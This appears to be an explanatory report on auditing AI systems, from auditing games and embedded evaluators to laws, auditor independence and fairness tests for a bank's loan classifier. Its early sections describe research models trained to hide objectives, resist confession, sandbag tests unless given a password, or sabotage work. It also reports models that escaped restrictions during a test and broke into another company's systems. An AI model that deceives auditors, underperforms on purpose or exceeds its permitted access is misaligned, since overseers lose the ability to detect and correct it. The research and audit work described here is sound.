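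In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. After they trained it to resist questioning, black-box methods almost never made it reveal its objective. One of these methods had produced relevant information in 11.4% of samples from the original game's model. The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into features that a person can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited several different flaws. But the researchers already knew the secret and are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to it.

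People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) adds that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human team with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

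| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal values to make the model more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools, although they sometimes helped. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training against confession. Auditors found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the best black-box tools.

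White-box access may still be useful, because the results depended heavily on how well the agent used its tools. When the agent had a tool for continuing raw text without a helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. Some white-box tools also produced false leads that distracted it from better ones. The "black-box" access tested here is broader than what many customers get. The three best tools require control over how the prompt reaches the model, but a customer may have only a chat interface.

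Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, and the auditing agent could guess ten times, so the success rates do not measure how often it would wrongly report a hidden behavior in a model that has none. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models for another to audit. Two of the models were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. They did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to attract suspicion. The auditing team did not know which models were sandbagging or how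 many.

In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal values. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. Transcripts and prompts helped little because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model's answers. Internal values correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but the models' odd habits also triggered false alarms.

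In the second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models. Training on one correctly answered test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly, still below the average for guessing. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, even when nobody can be sure it is present. The game involved few models and only one auditing team, so it does not give reliable error rates.

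Auditors do better when a model does not conceal what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested its own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher given two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur, because its summaries lost the clearest evidence among thousands of conversations. The transcripts contained enough evidence for this audit to succeed, provided someone read the right ones.

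### Security, trade secrets and privacy

The more access an auditor has, the more harm a leak can do. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it indefinitely, without the safeguards on the provider's interface. Code and training methods may be trade secrets. The data used to build a loan classifier consists of people's financial records, and Cen and Alur note that regulators in the EU may handle personal data only when necessary and proportionate. Some laws let companies withhold information. California's privacy act, for example, requires certain businesses to submit risk assessments but not to reveal trade secrets in them.

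A secure interface can let an auditor analyze a model without the provider handing over the weights. The auditor sends an analysis, and the provider runs it on the model and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box access*, and in their comparison it allows every test that full white-box access does, including fine-tuning. The provider has to limit how much data it returns, or an auditor could reconstruct the weights piece by piece. The auditor also needs evidence that the analysis ran on the right model, such as an attestation from the processor.

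Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team read secret documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Embedded assessments go further by having an evaluator work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI could summarise material too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary or check at least some of it against the originals. Secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse auditors access, because companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers.

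For personal records, the auditor can more simply run its calculations on the bank's computers and take away only totals, leaving out any group so small that its total would identify someone.

Staged access limits all these risks by giving an auditor only what the current question requires. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, with access increasing at each level. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, though an auditor at the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company.

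The bank could apply the same idea by starting with queries and asking for weights or documents if the results show an unexplained gap. This would work for approval rates but not for a well-hidden backdoor, because the query results would look clean whether or not the backdoor existed. For that risk, the bank has to arrange deeper access before any test has failed, ideally before training begins, while it can still insist on supplying the random numbers itself.

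## Who should be allowed to audit, and who decides what is published?

An auditor with full access to a bank's loan system might find that it wrongly declines applicants from one district. Those applicants gain nothing if the bank can dismiss the auditor or cut the finding from the report. AI companies and their evaluators argued over the same problem in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their offices.

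### Six kinds of auditor

Cen and Alur divide auditors into internal, external and third-party, which puts regulators and journalists in one group although their powers differ greatly. The table lists them separately and adds the people the system makes decisions about.

| Auditor of the loan system | Access | Incentives | What only this auditor does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's internal team | Almost everything the bank holds, all year | Careers depend on the bank | Can examine a change before it goes live |
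| A firm the bank pays | Whatever the contract grants, usually in confidence | Wants the bank to hire it again | Can supply specialists for confidential work on the date the bank needs them |
| A public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Answers to politicians; often short of specialists | Can compel answers and impose penalties |
| Researchers with a legal right to data | The data that the law covers | Careers reward new and striking results | Can publish from internal data that the company did not choose to share |
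| Uninvited researchers and journalists | Public interfaces, public records, leaks | Want attention; risk lawsuits or a closed account | Can ask a question that nobody has authorised |
| Applicants | Their own application and its result | Want their own case put right | Know when the facts the model used about them are wrong |

The internal team's access is hard to replace, as Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 showed. But the team reports to the bank, so applicants learn what it found only if the bank tells them.

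An authority's usefulness depends on its legal powers. US bank examiners can go into a bank and demand its records. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has relied on developers' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

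Authorities also have political superiors. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Public bodies can be secretive too. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, describes a letter in which more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its voluntary security framework for AI.

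Uninvited researchers have the least access, but they don't need a company's approval to publish. They ran many of the tests of live language model services described earlier.

### When the audited company pays

The audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". Suppose an audit firm charges a bank $200,000 a year, and a critical report would raise the firm's chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. The report would cost the firm an expected $80,000 in next year's fees, even if nobody at the bank had asked for a favourable result.

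The best evidence on whether companies should choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. The reform combined several changes, so the result does not show which mattered most. Judgements about a model's safety are also harder to recheck than readings from a chimney.

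A central pool of audit funding for AI would need someone to run it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which enforces rules on the brokerage firms that fund it. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed such a body, which would test advanced models before release. Pooled funding would weaken the tie between each company and its auditor, but the companies would still pay as a group, and could influence the tests if they also governed the body.

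Auditors could also refuse payment. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced models, says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Someone else must then fund the work, and donors have their own interests and opinions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk.

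Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to avoid financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. The Next Web pointed out in its headline that Anthropic pays the firm and says in the same announcement that this is not how it should work. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude, so its financial interest extends beyond the audit fee.

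A company can withdraw the access an evaluator's work depends on, so even an evaluator that refuses a fee is not fully independent. Who selects the auditor therefore matters at least as much as who pays. Random assignment addressed both problems in Gujarat, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

### The September pledges

In the past, outside evaluators mainly tested finished models, through an interface and shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses dangers that arise earlier, inside the company. Its main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during an internal test and broke into another company's systems. Testing the final model could not have prevented the attack,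 because it took place during development. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it wants to be one of the embedded evaluators.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access." Days later, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

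There was little experience to build on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the nonprofit GovAI, describes two earlier exercises. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

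The GovAI paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
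| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's choice, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
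| Who hears of serious concerns? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually government |

The recommendation on access would shift the burden of justification from the evaluator to the developer. An evaluator would get whatever it asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which the developer would have to share with the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators will come across trade secrets by accident and that assessments take staff away from other work, but they note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. Those inspectors usually have legal authority, which the September pledges did not give evaluators.

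Stephen Casper co-authored this paper and led the earlier one arguing that black-box access is not enough, so the two papers are not fully independent support for deeper access.

### The October negotiations

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

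*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

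Anthropic's exception is a weak point. A new firm has the least bargaining power and the strongest reason to please the company it audits, so it needs editorial protection more than an established firm does. If inexperience is the concern, Anthropic could send corrections and publish its own reply to anything it disputes.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with Accenture.

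### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four outside assessors. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they would investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo will publish two reports.
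- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by unintended means.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from scored attempts). It sets its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
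- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings as the work proceeds.

The details about METR and Goodfire come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. It is awkward for an auditor to audit a company that might buy it, even if no sale follows.

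The other assessors have interests too. Apollo advertises a product called Watcher. It also argues, in *All Science Papers*, that third-party assessments of training runs should become standard, and says it intends to carry them out. Apollo's rules bar employees from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce also develops software for analysing AI agents, so it could benefit from wider use of outside evaluation.

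None of these arrangements gives evaluators the same freedom as an employee. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

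OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. No binding standards exist, but GovAI had published detailed recommendations eight weeks earlier. Restricting interviews is especially harmful because an auditor who does not know about a problem cannot request the document that describes it, but can learn of the problem from an employee who mentions it in passing.

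### Apollo's complaint

The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite result. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

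The November announcement leaves room for both accounts. It listed four claims for Apollo to assess, in two stages:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models, checkpoints (copies saved during training) and records, which could allow for a narrow start. But if Meinke's description is right and covers the whole pilot, Apollo can test only part of the first claim. Finding no problems in one part of one model's training would show little about the rest of that training and nothing about how OpenAI's staff use its models.

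Apollo has a commercial reason to want broader assessments, and OpenAI has a reason to prefer narrow ones, so readers should not treat either side's summary as conclusive. A published scope that named the models, training stages and kinds of record would have let outsiders judge for themselves. Apollo did secure the right to publicly describe the limits on its work. Without that right, readers of the final reports might never have learned that the two sides disagreed about the scope.

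### Trade secrets and the right to redact

Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. A report that explained how to evade a monitor would help attackers, and details of training methods would help competitors. In its September principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow this when they find a software flaw. A delay is reasonable if it has an end date, because the public still gets the finding.

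Redaction is harder to control because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a company saved money by monitoring only a tenth of its agents, that figure would interest a competitor and also be the most important number in the audit. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

In an early test of this question, OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from the company. They said that, apart from exclusions they identified, nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing, but outsiders cannot check this. The companies that participated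 in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Under the November agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

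Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because embedded assessment is meant to cover risks that arise before release. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on evidence the public never sees, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed.

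Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company a narrowly defined right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any cut affects the conclusions. Readers would then know that something is missing, but not what it is. A stronger safeguard would be to let someone outside the company settle disputes over what counts as a secret.

The EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly this way. Under its Article 40, researchers who study risks from very large online platforms and search engines can apply to a national regulator for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that it does not hold the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request,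 and the regulator decides. AI audits would also benefit from letting the company argue for secrecy while leaving the decision to someone else.

### What laws and pledges require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced models must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance |
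| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but no annual independent audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, but no annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts |
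| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force | Approved researchers can obtain internal data from the largest platforms and search engines |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out developers' duties in New York and California.

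The Illinois law requires a developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with one section of the law, according to the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework. The auditor therefore checks whether the company met its legal duties, not whether its models are safe. The law also keeps the auditee-pays arrangement, since the company retains the auditor.

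The European Commission can evaluate a model without that conflict, because the company neither selects nor pays the evaluator. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can do so when the information a company has supplied is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the penalties behind this power can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission to examine every model each year, so this power does not replace routine audits.

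The Commission has also enforced researchers' right of access under the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers access to public data. But the right applies only to services the Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It would help a researcher study how a large platform ranks posts, but would not give access to the bank's loan classifier or the language model behind its memos.

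The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

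The audits have no completion deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before any audit had begun. That deadline may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of meeting the accord. If short pilots on terms the company negotiated count as hiring an auditor, the accord commits companies to much less than Altman promised in September.

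None of the three state laws covers the bank as a lender, though they may cover the developer of the language model it rents. For the classifier, the bank's examiners are still the outside auditors with the strongest powers.

### Should auditors need accreditation?

An accreditation scheme would let only approved organisations carry out certain audits. It could test whether an auditor has the necessary skills, money and independence, which a buyer such as the bank cannot easily judge. Companies would also find it harder to hire an undemanding firm and call the result an independent audit. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

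Whoever controls the list of approved auditors can keep critics off it. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's September call for coordinated testing. If those companies also decided who could audit, they could impose their own choice of evaluators on everyone. A government list carries a similar risk where politicians have informal influence over the testing agency.

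Strict conflict-of-interest rules could also leave too few auditors. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and under the ban discussed in October it might have had to choose between them. If so, the public would lose an evaluator able to compare the two companies' practices. A waiting period before an individual evaluator joins a competitor would address the fear of leaks more directly.

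Disclosure is a less restrictive alternative to accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for their work, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. Readers can then see who paid, what the company refused and who could change the text, but they may lack the expertise to judge the audit. Accreditation therefore makes most sense for audits that the law requires, such as those in Illinois, because a weak auditor could help a company appear to comply. People without accreditation should remain free to test a system and publish what they find.

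### Protection for uninvited research

Many AI companies' terms of service restrict outside audits by forbidding prompts that safety tests need, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms deter researchers, who fear lawsuits or losing their accounts. They ask companies to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical one, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension.

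The main objection is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a company often cannot tell from the prompts whether the claim is true. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent institutions such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that companies could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Requiring an institution to vouch for researchers excludes some of the uninvited auditors the proposal is meant to help, including many journalists. An appeals process is open to everyone, but it restores an account only after the research has stopped.

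Company programmes that give selected researchers access are no substitute for legal protection, because the company chooses who examines it. A promise not to sue is also weaker than a law, because the company can withdraw it. Legal protection should cover research whether or not the company likes the result, provided the research causes no avoidable harm, respects other people's data and gives the company a limited time to fix dangerous flaws.

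Testing the bank is harder still. A researcher might want to submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the district, but knowingly making a false loan application to a bank can be a crime in the US. An authority could run such tests or authorise others to run them. Real applicants can also help by pooling their applications and the bank's answers. People who were refused are more likely to take part, so the sample could not reliably measure the gap in approval rates, but it could give an examiner reason to demand the complete records.

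## Why are fairness, explainability, assurance and accountability separate requirements?

The loan system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose an examiner obtains the bank's complete lending records and finds that the classifier approves applicants from both districts at the same rate. The examiner still doesn't know whether anyone can explain a refusal to the applicant, how strong the evidence is that the classifier works, or who is accountable if it stops working.

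### Fairness

*Group fairness* compares results between groups. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, call it collective fairness and distinguish equality of outcome from equality of opportunity. For two districts, A and B, equality of outcome requires

share of A's applicants approved = share of B's applicants approved

Equality of opportunity usually compares only the people who deserve approval, which here means those who would repay:

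share of A's good payers approved = share of B's good payers approved

Equality of opportunity and equality of outcome can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from district A would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 from district B. A classifier that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 30, which satisfies equality of opportunity but not equality of outcome. If the bank instead approved 45 from each district, it would reject at least 15 applicants in A who would repay and lend to at least 15 in B who would default. Akula and Garibay point out that no algorithm can meet every reasonable criterion of fairness at once, so an auditor has to name the criterion before running the test.

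*Individual fairness* requires a lender to treat similar applicants similarly, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, use a strict version that separates the facts a company may use from those it may not. If the district is a forbidden fact, the classifier h must satisfy

h(permitted facts, A) = h(permitted facts, B)

for every possible set of permitted facts. A classifier that meets this condition can still approve far fewer people from B if permitted facts such as income differ between the districts.

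### Explainability

Explainability is the degree to which someone can accurately give a person the reasons for a model's output. The most direct way to achieve it is to use a model simple enough to read. For example, a scorecard might give a firm 3 points for two years of trading and 2 points for holding three months' costs in cash, subtract 2 points for a recent missed payment, and approve at 3 points or more. A firm with 18 months of trading, enough cash and no missed payments gets 2 points and is refused. Its owner can see the whole reason and that the firm would qualify in six months.

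Developers often explain a complex model after the fact, using a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that these explanations cannot be fully faithful. If the simple model matched the complex one everywhere, a bank could use the simple one instead. If it matches for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for one in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.

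Even a model that closely imitates another's outputs can base them on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have used only those. An imitation of the loan classifier could similarly base a refusal on the district when the classifier based it on income, or the reverse.

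Rudin argues that the usual defence of complex models, their greater accuracy, does not hold for data with meaningful columns, such as the figures in a loan application. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. In criminal justice, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

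This is a good argument for giving the bank a readable classifier, at least until a complex one proves clearly better on the bank's own data. The argument is much weaker for the model that writes memos, because no scorecard can turn accounts and letters into prose. The bank can find out whether a memo is right by checking each statement against the documents, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote what it did.

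### Assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, resting on evidence that others can examine. In safety engineering, the document that sets this out is a *safety case*, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a structured argument supported by evidence. For the loan classifier, one such case might contain:

- **Claim:** the classifier now deciding applications is the one the risk committee approved in January.
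- **Evidence:** the committee's signature on the file's hash, and an attestation of the software on the server.
- **Argument:** the attested software refuses any file without an approved hash, so the file it loaded must be the approved one.

The weak point is the argument that links the evidence to the claim. If someone flips bits in memory after the file has loaded, the signature and the attestation are still genuine, but the claim they support is false. A reviewer therefore has to examine the reasoning as well as the documents.

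Strong assurance does not make a system good. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An auditor with enough data could be just as confident that the loan classifier is unfair.

### Accountability

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European government, but the definition also applies to a bank.

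The consequences need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only criticise an agency may still be effective if parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information without commitment.

| Arrangement at the bank | What is missing |
|---|---|
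| The bank describes its classifier on its website | A particular forum, and any duty to answer its questions |
| Helpline staff explain refusals but can neither change them nor report problems | Judgement and consequences |
| The bank asks local firms for their views before it adopts a classifier | Justification of past conduct; this is consultation |
| An examiner questions the head of lending and can penalise the bank | Nothing |

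The actor in this definition is a person or an organisation, so a bank that blames its classifier for a bad decision has not identified who is accountable.

### Four loan models

A classifier can pass a fairness test even after someone has tampered with it. Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two districts, and the approved classifier accepts 50 from each. Someone then tampers with it so that, in each district, it refuses ten people it would have accepted and accepts ten it would have refused. Each district still has 50 approvals, so the test for equality of outcome gives the same result, although 40 of the 200 applicants received a different decision.

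A second fairness test, equality of opportunity, might also miss the tampering. If the original classifier had approved exactly the people who would repay, the tampered one would approve 80% of them in both districts, so equality of opportunity would still hold. When decisions are compared with the reference copy's, each randomly chosen application has a 20% chance of revealing the change, so 21 applications give a 99% chance of detecting it.

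Now suppose nobody has altered the classifier, but it approves 60 applicants from A and 30 from B. It passes the identity check because its hash matches the approved one, but it fails on equality of outcome because B's approval rate is half of A's. Protecting it from tampering would only preserve this gap. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a proposal to treat an algorithm as potentially discriminatory when one group's approval rate is less than 0.8 times another's, a threshold adapted from a US rule on employment.

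A model can be fully explainable without anyone being accountable for it. A third bank uses the scorecard described earlier and prints it on every refusal letter. The consultant who chose the points has left, no committee has taken responsibility for them, and nobody reviews complaints. An applicant can prove that the scorecard counted one late payment twice, but no one has to reply to her.

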